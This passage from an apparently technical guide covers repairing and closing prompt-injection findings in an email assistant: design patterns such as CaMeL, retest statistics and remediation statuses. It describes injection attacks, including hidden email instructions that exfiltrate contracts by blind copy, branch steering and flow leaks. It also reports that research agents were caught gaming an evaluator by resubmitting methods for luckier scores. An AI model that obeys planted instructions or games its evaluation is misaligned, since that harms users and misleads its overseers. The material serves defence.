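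The labels work only as well as the model has been trained to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings do not create a hard security boundary, and that the difficulty is making labels change what the model does. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), attackers can trick a model into following planted instructions even after developers have fine-tuned it to recognise the delimiters.

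Testers should measure how often the model follows the right source when sources conflict, and separately how often it still follows a document's instructions when the user wants it to. For example, an employee might reasonably ask the assistant to fill in a form by following the attached guide, and a model that ranks sources too strictly would refuse. The builder may also have to change its own code, because pasting an email into the user's message gives the email the user's rank.

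A model that ranked its sources perfectly could still be misled. If an email contains false bank details and an employee asks for the bank details, the model will report the false ones without obeying any instruction in the email.

### Removing learned information

Some findings concern information a model has learned, such as a memorised customer address or detailed instructions for making a weapon. Unlearning is further training that makes the model less likely to produce the chosen information and is meant to preserve the rest of what it learned. Deleting every copy of the material from the training data and training a new model from scratch would be more dependable, but is rarely practical for a large model.

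A model that replies "I don't know" after unlearning may still hold the information. Testers should ask again in other languages, in multiple-choice form and through jailbreaks. They should also train the model briefly on related material that leaves the answer out. If the answer soon returns, the unlearning had only hidden it. The most likely side effect is the loss of related knowledge, so a model that has unlearned the details of a dangerous virus may also do worse on questions about vaccines.

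Unlearning does little to prevent prompt injection because there is no particular fact to remove. The model follows hidden instructions using the same ability it uses to follow its user's instructions.

### Replacing the model

A builder can't retrain a rented model, but it can switch to another one. In the vendor's tracing test, a different model cut successful thefts from 12 of 50 runs to three. The apparent improvement is uncertain because three in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, and the attacker may have tuned the email to the old model. The vendor should write new attacks for the new model before relying on the lower figure.

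Switching models changes every behaviour at once, so the vendor has to repeat its tests of ordinary tasks, its tests from closed findings and its checks on filter thresholds. It can run both models on the same mail for a few weeks, showing employees only the old model's output, and then switch a small group of customers before the rest. The switch fails as a repair if the new model resists the original attack but has a serious weakness that the old one lacked.

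### A study of automated repair

AI agents may be able to do some of the research needed to repair a model. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten failures in a study first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's false belief |
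| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately "knows" to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the content |
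| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small open model on one GPU, and submit the result to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test examples. On all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents didn't know about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

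The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

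Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could revise their ideas after every result, while the human participants submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. A fair test would let people revise too. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is probably luck. The participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field, since staff at leading AI companies have more time, resources and incentive to develop an idea.

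A smaller experiment more closely resembled a commercial repair. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and reached 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising against that audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the repair worked. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

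The study suggests that finding a candidate repair can take only days if good tests already exist. An earlier system for automated safety training, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. At the study's rate of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost roughly $960 in model fees, excluding GPUs. A company that hosts its own small open model could attempt such a search within the short-term window.

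Automation shortens the rest of the schedule much less. A newly discovered weakness has no benchmark, so someone has to build one before the agents can start. The provider still has to check for side effects and move its customers to the new version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns of systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a team wrongly confident that its repair has succeeded. Fixed tests reduce that risk but don't remove it. A monitor caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. It seems reasonable to ask a provider for a candidate repair within weeks and to allow months for evaluation and migration.

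### Design patterns for agents

An architectural repair limits what can happen when the model follows instructions from an untrusted source, on the assumption that it sometimes will. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
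| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Pick an unwanted action from the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what those calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
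| Dual LLM | A model with tools refers to outside text only by a label, and a model without tools reads it | Change the value behind the label |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and any text-reading models | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

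The vendor's short-term repair is already a strict version of the dual LLM pattern, because the part that reads outside mail passes nothing to the part that acts. To restore one-step replies, the vendor has to let some information through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute suitable for an email and calendar assistant.

### How CaMeL keeps outside text from choosing actions

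The best-known code-then-execute design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee tells the assistant to answer Dana, a supplier, with the delivery date of the order in her latest email. A CaMeL-style assistant would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model, which sees the employee's request but not the email, writes a short program: find Dana's latest email, extract the order number, look up the date, and send it to Dana.
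2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the order number, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag recording where it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

If Dana's email contains a hidden instruction to send a contract, the quarantined model may return nonsense instead of an order number. But no line of the program sends a contract, and the quarantined model can't add such a line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, explains that the injection can only change the value of a variable.

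An attacker can still do damage by changing a value. If the employee had asked the assistant to send a quote to the address given in the email, an attacker could have supplied a different address, and a plain dual LLM design would have used it. CaMeL's tags are meant to prevent this by letting a policy forbid the send tool from using a recipient that came from outside text, but somebody has to write that policy for each tool.

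CaMeL's tracking of information flow has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* how a program could leak whether an account balance is high. In simplified form, the program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the flag stays the same, so CaMeL never marks it as secret, and a later step can reveal it by sending an email. CaMeL's plans also use a restricted form of Python, whose features make it hard to guarantee where information flows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security, which would add development time.

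### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's security results are strong. Garby and colleagues report that only two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, a case Debenedetti and colleagues place outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Other teams later found no successful attacks with the policies switched on, but the agents completed far fewer tasks.

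| Test | Tasks completed with the CaMeL design | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated banking, by Garby and colleagues | 18 of 48 | About twice as many with the policies off |
| Full AgentDojo set, in *SecureClaw* (2026) | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw, a rival design |
| Desktop tasks, by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* | 31 of 109 at the first attempt; 62 of 109 within five | 109 of 109 without the isolation |

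The figures aren't directly comparable. The SecureClaw test ran CaMeL through an adapter and came from the developers of a competing system. The 109 desktop tasks appear to be the ones the unprotected agent had completed, which would guarantee that agent a perfect score. Foerster and colleagues also left out CaMeL's policies, so those losses come from planning alone. Their headline claim that the agent keeps up to 57% of its performance depends on giving it five attempts and having someone pick the one that worked.

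Planning ahead is hard on a desktop because the privileged model has no access to the screen. Its plan needs a branch for every cookie banner or failed click that might occur. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo's simulated email and banking tools. The branches also allow an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement can trigger a step already in the plan, so that the agent clicks through to the attacker's website.

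Garby and colleagues recovered much of the lost usefulness by letting a plan mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. If the plan hadn't marked the file as trusted, the agent would have blocked the attack but couldn't have done the task. When the user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, no rule about where data comes from can separate a good instruction from a bad one.

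The email assistant's vendor should probably use this architecture for a few common requests, such as sending a delivery date or confirming an appointment, and keep the existing split for everything else. Short, predictable tasks need fewer branches, and the vendor can write the policies by hand.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

OpenAI and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely cured. He says an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk, and he warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures. Yet Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including researchers from Google and IBM, offer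 agents with "provable resistance to prompt injection", and Garby and colleagues have computer-checked security theorems.

Most of these claims are compatible because they cover different things.

| Claim | What it covers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David C and OpenAI: probably no complete cure | Whether a model will follow planted instructions | How far software around the model can limit the harm |
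| *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data*: perfect prevention is impossible | Models that process instructions and data through the same representations | How often attacks succeed, and what different architectures could do |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues: provable resistance | Consequential actions by agents that follow a restrictive pattern | False or distorted content |
| CaMeL: security by design | Which tools run, and the data flows that its policies restrict | Wrong values, weak policies and leaks that the tags miss |
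| Garby and colleagues: machine-checked theorems | Information flow in any program written in their language | Wrongly labelled sources, and plans that trust malicious data |

David C recommends the CaMeL paper and the design patterns as examples of protective design, so he evidently doesn't think they contradict his view. The impossibility argument rests partly on the fact that finite training can't certify a model against an infinite number of wordings. That rules out a guarantee, but a model without one could still resist nearly every attack that anyone tries.

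Researchers disagree more substantially about general-purpose agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that such agents can have reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Foerster and colleagues are more hopeful, because the quality of the planning model mattered most in their tests, and planning models keep improving. The losses in task performance measured so far favour the cautious view.

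A vendor can defend a narrow claim, such as "an outside email can't make the assistant write to a new address", but should not claim that the assistant is immune to prompt injection. A buyer offered guarantees should ask which actions they cover, who wrote the policies, and whether the policies were on when the vendor measured how many tasks the product completes.

### Keeping long-term work from lapsing

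Once the immediate harm has stopped, the people who handled the incident move on to newer findings, and a repair due in six months is easy to postpone. Each milestone in the plan should therefore be a result that someone can check, with a consequence if it doesn't arrive. "Continue discussions with the model provider" would be complete on any date. For the email assistant, counting from the evaluation of the finding, the plan might read:

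| Day | Milestone | If it is missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | The model provider says whether its next model will address distorted summaries | The vendor begins testing other models |
| 75 | A prototype sends delivery dates without exposing the planning model to outside mail | The vendor drops one-step replies from the plan |
| 120 | The prototype completes 170 of 200 ordinary requests and blocks every test attack | The vendor limits it to appointment confirmations |
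| 150 | The vendor has tested the best available model on 200 new attacks against summaries | Summaries stop showing payment details |
| 180 | A named executive decides whether to keep summarising outside mail | The feature switches off |

The plan's budget should cover the engineers' time, repeated test runs and the weeks when two models run side by side, and it should last until the decision date. If a manager wants to cut the budget before then, the plan should treat the cut as a decision about the risk and require that manager to withdraw the feature or seek a formal risk acceptance.

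The decision date matters most when the repair depends on another company. The vendor can't force its provider to retrain a model, but it can decide in advance how long it will offer the feature without that repair. Day 180 also falls just before FedRAMP's 192-day limit, when the vendor would have to label the weakness as accepted. If the default on the decision date is to switch the feature off, somebody has to look at the latest test results and sign to keep it on. The vendor should give customers the date at the start, because those that rely on the summaries will need time to arrange another way of handling their mail.

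## Deciding when a finding can be closed

On day 48 the email assistant's vendor releases its repaired version, and the engineer who built it will probably want to close the finding. Repeating the attack once would give the vendor almost no evidence that the repair works. In the tracing test, the malicious email stole the contract in 12 of 50 runs, so a single repeat of the attack would fail about 76% of the time even without a repair.

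Twenty reruns are much better, because an unrepaired assistant would pass all 20 only about 0.4% of the time, but they test only one email. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks significantly better than the previous version. When testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose dramatically. A team that had rerun only the old attacks would have overestimated the improvement.

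Showing that a repair has failed is much easier than showing that it has worked. A single theft proves that the assistant can still leak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of testing an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. To conclude that thefts have become rare, a team needs a count, a defined set of attacks and a reliable way to recognise a success.

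### Five criteria

A finding about an AI system is ready to close when:

1. the original attack fails in repeated runs
2. variants that the developers have never seen also fail
3. a tester who knows how the repair works can't defeat it in a stated amount of time
4. legitimate tasks still work
5. monitoring finds no recurrence for a stated period.

The fourth criterion is there because an assistant that refuses every request would pass the first three.

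CoSAI's incident framework recommends penetration testing, red-team exercises and an attempt to reproduce the attack before a system returns to service, but it sets no pass marks for them. The team has to set its own, and should do so before testing starts. Otherwise it can decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), similarly begins with a written requirement, which ideally names the attackers and assumptions it covers. Developers then describe their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wrote this for safeguards against the misuse of advanced models, but the same order works well for closing findings. For the email assistant, the requirement might be that an outside email can't make the assistant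 send company data to an address the employee has never written to.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an attack has the same probability, p, of succeeding on each attempt. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. After a test with no successes, the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

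A team needs 299 clean runs to show that the success rate is below 1%. After 50 clean runs, the rate could still be almost 6%.

A 1% success rate sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. The probability of at least one success in K independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of 392 attempts, which raise the chance to 98%. The table combines the two formulas, assuming the true rate is at the upper bound.

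| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

If the attack succeeds once during the test, the team can't keep adding runs until the average looks acceptable. A plan that allows one success from the start needs 473 runs to support the same 1% bound. The team also can't repeat the whole test until it gets a clean batch, because an assistant with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one batch of 299 runs, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The record should include every batch and the reason for each retest.

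These tests can also reject a good repair. If the true attack success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% target, a batch of 299 runs still has a 26% chance of containing at least one successful attack. Developers may find this unfair, but they then have a specific attack to investigate.

### What the upper bound leaves out

The upper bound applies only to the kind of attack in the test. If all 299 emails hide their instructions in white text, the result is weak evidence about instructions in a calendar invitation. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate as an estimate about a wider population of attacks, which the team has to define. The definition should cover the attacker's goals, what counts as success, and conditions such as the model's settings and the number of attempts.

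The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but in many tests they aren't. Suppose a team sends ten emails 30 times each. If each email either always works or never works, the team has effectively tested only ten attacks, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Runs can also affect each other through shared memory. If the application caches replies, a repeated run may return the first answer without calling the model.

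Each independent unit should be a new email, run once in a fresh session. Emails written by one language model may still have a lot in common, so it helps to have several models and some people write them.

An average success rate of 10% could mean that every email works one time in ten, or that one email in ten works every time. In the first case, an attacker who sends the same email 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, the chance stays at 10%, but an attacker who finds a working email can use it on everyone. A team should run each successful email again, perhaps 50 times, to learn which case applies.

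Comparisons of results before and after a repair need the same number of attempts each time. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The study had effectively counted the best of 392 responses for the new method but one response for the established method. A vendor could similarly make a repair look more effective than it is by allowing 25 attempts per email before the repair and one afterwards.

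Repetition can have a large effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak technique, to an older Llama model 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In CAISI's tests of AI agents, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

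The team should also run a sample of its new variants on the unrepaired system. If hardly any of them work there, their failure on the repaired system is no evidence that the repair did anything.

### Who should run the retest

The person who made the repair can run the first checks, but someone else should decide whether it passes, because the person who made it has a deadline and is likely to test the cases they already thought about.

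*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives unusually specific advice on testers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, the developer hires people with proven skill at evading safeguards and pays them large sums if they succeed. The testers own no shares in the company, since shareholders could lose money by finding a serious flaw. They have at least the resources and information a real attacker would have.

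For the email assistant, this means giving the tester the design documents, including the recipient rule and the split between reading and acting. Tests without that knowledge can be very misleading. Nasr and colleagues recorded attack success rates as low as 1% when they tested two prompting-based defences with a benchmark's fixed attacks, and above 95% when they adapted the attacks.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to this kind of test, because a skilled tester learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. Testing time is a better measure. Clymer and colleagues plot how many harmful requests each tester gets the system to fulfil against the hours spent evading its safeguards. A closure record could state that two testers spent 40 hours each without stealing a document. It should also describe their skills, since 40 hours from a beginner is much weaker evidence.

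The developers shouldn't see the new attack emails until the test is over. If they tune the repair to those emails, the test no longer measures how the repair handles unfamiliar ones. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues exclude their testers' attacks from training, except for the routine patching that would also happen after release. Once the result is final, the emails can go into the regression tests, and the next retest will need new ones.

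UK AISI recommends using third parties either to gather evidence or to assess evidence the developer has gathered. A small vendor may not be able to afford this for every finding. It could reserve outside testers for the most severe findings and ask an engineer from another team to check the rest. A customer can also run a few tests on a dummy mailbox, which would at least show whether the vendor fixed the version the customer uses.

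### Errors in automated grading

Nobody wants to read 3,000 transcripts, so teams usually have software or a language model decide which attacks succeeded. Its mistakes change the measured success rate:

Measured rate = (detection rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems with the same true success rate of 50%. A grader that is 80% accurate on both could measure 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A repair can cause the same problem by changing the style of the model's answers. Claude 2.1, for example, had a safe way of responding that two automated graders often marked as harmful.

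False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5%, and the grader detects 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. In 3,000 runs it would flag about 73, but only 13 or 14 of those would be real successes. People can check 73 transcripts by hand, so this error is manageable.

Successful attacks that the grader misses are more dangerous than false alarms because nobody reviews them. If a grader detects only 80% of successes, a team needs 373 clean runs instead of 299 to support a 1% bound on the attack's success rate. The team can measure the detection rate by mixing known successes into the runs being graded. A grader that finds 50 out of 50 probably detects at least 94% of similar cases.

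For contract theft, the team can mostly avoid using a model as a grader, because the mail server's log records whether a message left and where it went. The check also has to cover every other way a contract could get out, such as calendar invitations.

The test cases need checking too. The 160 requests in the Llama experiment came from a collection of supposedly harmful prompts, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts in the collection's political category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A high success rate on such a set could keep a finding open unnecessarily.

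### Matching the threshold to the harm

A team should base its threshold on how many successful attacks it could tolerate. If the email assistant faces 100 attacks a day across all customers, as in the filtering example, a 1% success rate means about one theft a day. A 0.1% rate means about one every ten days, which is still far too many for confidential contracts.

To expect no more than one theft a year, the vendor would need a rate below about 0.003%, and showing that would take roughly 109,000 clean runs. Those runs might cost only about $4,000 at the price Owiredu-Ashley paid, but it would be hard to write 109,000 attacks that differ enough to count as independent. For serious harm, it therefore makes more sense to block the action in ordinary code, which an engineer can inspect, and to use the attack tests to look for gaps in the block.

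The figures below are a reasonable starting point, but they don't come from a published standard.

| What one success would cause | Upper bound to show | Clean runs | Further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd wording in a summary | 5% | 59 | None |
| A false fact that an employee might act on | 1% | 299 | One day with a tester who knows the repair |
| Confidential data leaving the company | 0.1% | 2,995 | A block in code, and outside testers |
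| Help with a weapon that could kill many people | No single rate is enough | Depends on the risk model | A full safety case |

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example for dangers like the one in the last row. The developer first sets a limit on expected harm, then uses the testers' results to estimate how much time the safeguards would add to an attack and how many attackers would fail or give up as a result. They acknowledge that the estimate is highly uncertain. They also say the approach is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, which is the case with contract theft.

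The speed of the harm also affects how much a team can rely on monitoring. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, the risk passed the limit three months after someone found a universal jailbreak, so a developer that corrects problems within one month would have time to respond. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to harm that needs a long series of requests. For contract theft, monitoring can reveal that the repair has failed but can't prevent the first loss.

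A month without alerts is also weak evidence if nobody attacked the system. The team should estimate how many attacks the assistant received and send harmless test attacks to dummy mailboxes on the live service. If the monitoring misses those, the lack of other alerts is very weak evidence.

### Five statuses and their evidence

Many ticketing systems offer only "open" and "closed", which encourages teams to close a finding as soon as the harm stops. A team needs at least five statuses. Four follow definitions that FedRAMP (2026) wrote for cloud services, and "contained" comes from incident response. The last column lists suggested evidence for AI findings.

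| Status | What it means | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contained | The harmful path is off, but the cause is untouched | A direct test of that path and the obvious alternatives |
| Partly mitigated | The likelihood or impact is lower, but a real risk remains | Counts from the same test before and after the change |
| Fully mitigated | The likelihood or impact is negligible, but the weakness still exists | The first four criteria, tested with the permanent controls on, and a written figure for "negligible" |
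| Remediated | The weakness is gone and tests no longer detect it | All five criteria, with temporary controls off during the attack tests, and an inspection of the change that removed the weakness |
| Accepted | The organisation won't remove or fully mitigate the weakness, or hasn't done so in time | A signed decision, with current test results |

FedRAMP doesn't define "negligible" numerically, so two vendors could use the same status for very different risks. A buyer should ask the vendor for its figure and the number of test runs it is based on.

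A finding should be closed completely only when its status is "remediated". A fully mitigated finding can leave the team's active queue, but it should stay on the register with a list of the controls that keep the risk down. Otherwise, someone may remove a control years later without knowing why it was there. A finding can be "accepted" and have another status at the same time. For instance, the distorted summaries could be partly mitigated and accepted, and the record should show both.

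Teams also shouldn't dismiss an attack just because they can't reproduce it. FedRAMP allows a provider to call a vulnerability a false positive only if it isn't present and never was. A few failed replays don't prove that if the attack works only occasionally. The report should stay open until the team has done enough runs or found another explanation for the original evidence.

### Accepting the remaining risk

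The person who accepts a risk must be named, have authority over the business that would suffer the loss, and be able to switch the feature off. An engineer who accepts a risk because the repair is late does not have that authority and cannot switch the feature off.

The vendor's executive can accept the risk only for the vendor, so each customer has to decide whether its own staff should keep using the feature. The vendor needs to disclose enough for that decision, including the test results and any controls the customer has to keep in place.

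When a vulnerability passes FedRAMP's 192-day limit, the provider has to label it as accepted, but the label doesn't close the finding or make the risk acceptable. The provider must still meet the shorter windows for reducing the impact, so it can't wait 192 days before acting.

FedRAMP's list of what to report about an accepted vulnerability is a poor template for the decision to accept one. The list includes the current rating and the provider's reason for accepting the vulnerability, but not a named owner or a review date. It also omits the estimated date of the next reduction in risk, which providers must report for other vulnerabilities. A finding could therefore lose its only target date when the provider marks it as accepted.

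Outside review may be limited as well. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, and usually only when a provider adds one or the agency updates its own risk assessment. The email assistant's distorted summaries are rated N2, so an agency following this advice might never examine them unless the vendor recommends a mitigation or the agency runs a higher-risk system.

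An organisation should therefore add the missing fields. On day 180, the vendor's record for the distorted summaries might read:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | Hidden text in outside mail can make a summary false |
| Evidence | 6 of 200 new attacks changed a fact (3%, with an upper bound of about 6%) |
| Controls | The application strips hidden text and warns about payment details |
| Reason | No available model resists these attacks fully, and customers use the summaries every day |
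| Owner | A named executive who can withdraw the feature |
| Review | In 90 days, or at the next model change if sooner |
| If nobody renews it | Summaries of outside mail switch off |

At each review, the owner should see new test results. If the tests only repeat the 200 attacks from the previous review, the owner can't tell whether attackers have found better ones. The owner should also ask whether a repair has become available, because continuing to accept a risk may be careless once it can be avoided.

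### What reopens a finding

A closed finding applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the attacks that were used. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes repeat evaluations as essential for tracking safeguards over time. Important changes can happen between scheduled retests, so the closure record should also list the events that trigger a retest.

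| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | Minimum retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | The new weights may lack the old resistance | New variants, ordinary tasks and a check of the grader |
| New tool or data source | It may give data another way out or let outside text in | Direct tests of the new route, and attacks aimed at it |
| New attack class | The earlier upper bound didn't cover it | A new set of attacks from that class, and a tester who can adapt them |
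| Removal of an interim control | The control may have been stopping attacks that the repair misses | The attack tests with that control off, before anyone removes it |
| A recurrence in live use | The repair has failed | Containment first, then all five criteria |

FedRAMP says providers should automatically look for vulnerabilities in new or significantly changed parts of a service. It separates routine changes from "transformative" ones, which introduce substantial new risks and need an in-depth assessment. A model provider might regard a new version of its model as routine, but if an application relies on that model to resist attacks, treating the change as transformative seems safer until tests show otherwise.

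Where possible, the builder should run these tests before the change reaches users. It can keep the old version in service until the new one passes. This isn't possible if the provider changes the model without notice, so the builder should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one. The builder should also run a small daily test, which might reveal an unannounced change.

If the same weakness returns, the team should reopen the original finding instead of creating a new one. A finding that has come back three times probably needs a different repair, and separate tickets would hide that history.

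### Closing the email assistant's finding

The finding to close is that an outside email can make the assistant send company data to an address the employee has never written to. The vendor writes its criteria before the final build is ready:

- **Success:** A theft is any company data reaching an unapproved address, whatever the route. The mail and network logs decide this, and a person reads every unclear case.
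- **Test system:** The build is identical to the one planned for release, but it uses dummy data. For the attack tests, the classifier and the approval step are off.
- **Unseen attacks:** People outside the repair team prepare 3,000 different emails after developers have finished the build. Each gets one run in a fresh session, followed by an ordinary request to send a document to a known supplier.
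- **Attack strength:** At least 30 of a random 300 of those emails must cause a theft on the unrepaired assistant.
- **Decision:** The repair's owner can't approve the closure.

Suppose the first build fails and the second passes:

| Test | Pass mark | First build | Second build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original email | No theft in 100 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen emails | No theft in 3,000 runs | 1 | 0 |
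| Forbidden addresses sent directly to the mail code | All 500 refused | 500 | 500 |
| Two outside testers with the design documents | No theft in 80 hours in total | Not started | No theft |
| Ordinary tasks | At least 190 of 200 completed | 194 | 192 |
| Live monitoring | No theft in 30 days, and all 20 planted attacks logged | Not started | No theft, 20 logged |

The first build had one theft in 3,000 runs, a rate of 0.03%, but the upper bound is about 0.16%, which is above the 0.1% target. When the vendor runs the successful email another 50 times, it works 41 times, so an attacker who found that email could use it against almost anyone.

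The logs show two mistakes in the code. When an employee replied to a forwarded message, the application passed the quoted text to the acting part along with the employee's instruction. The assistant then followed an instruction hidden in that text to blind-copy the attacker. The recipient rule and the 500 direct tests checked the main address and visible copies but not blind copies. A test that used only the original email would have missed both mistakes.

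Developers correct both mistakes and add blind copies to the direct tests. The vendor then commissions another 3,000 emails, because the developers have now seen the first set. None of the new emails leads to a theft, so the upper bound on the second build's theft rate is 0.1% for that kind of email. An engineer can also read the recipient rule and confirm that it covers every address field, which gives the vendor stronger grounds for confidence than the test result alone.

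The second build goes out on day 48, at first to a small group with the approval step still on. If the vendor removes that step for everyone on day 55, the 30 days of monitoring end on day 85. The finding stays listed as fully mitigated until then, and on day 85 the vendor can mark it remediated and close it. The separate finding about distorted summaries stays on the register as partly mitigated, and the executive's decision is due on day 180.

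## How long repairs take in practice

The email assistant's vendor repairs its worst finding by day 48 and closes it on day 85. That is respectable by real-world standards, since many organisations need about six weeks just to install a patch someone else wrote.

### Repair times across many organisations

The largest set of measurements covers ordinary software. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, found that the share of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) that were fully remediated fell from 38% to 26% in 2025. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, according to the passages quoted in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

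The 43-day median probably covers only the repairs that organisations finished. If they fully repaired 26% of the flaws, the full set has no median repair time yet, because fewer than half have been repaired. Reading 43 days as the time it takes to repair half of all KEVs would therefore be far too optimistic.

Workload may explain some of the decline, because CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had more KEVs to patch than before. Attackers' use of AI to find new flaws is a less likely cause, since the data predate its rapid growth. Some of the figures come from Qualys, which contributed more than one billion anonymised repair records over four annual reports (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits from alarming numbers. But its customers already pay someone to look for flaws, so other organisations may be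 slower.

A KEV usually has a patch available, so the figures mostly measure how long customers take to install it and exclude the vendor's time creating it. With a hosted AI product, nearly all of the delay can come from the vendor.

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests (authorised attacks on a customer's systems) that the testing company Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations. Testers rated 32% of findings about AI and LLM systems as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, the lowest share for any type of test. At those rates, about 20 of every 100 AI findings would be high-risk and still open.

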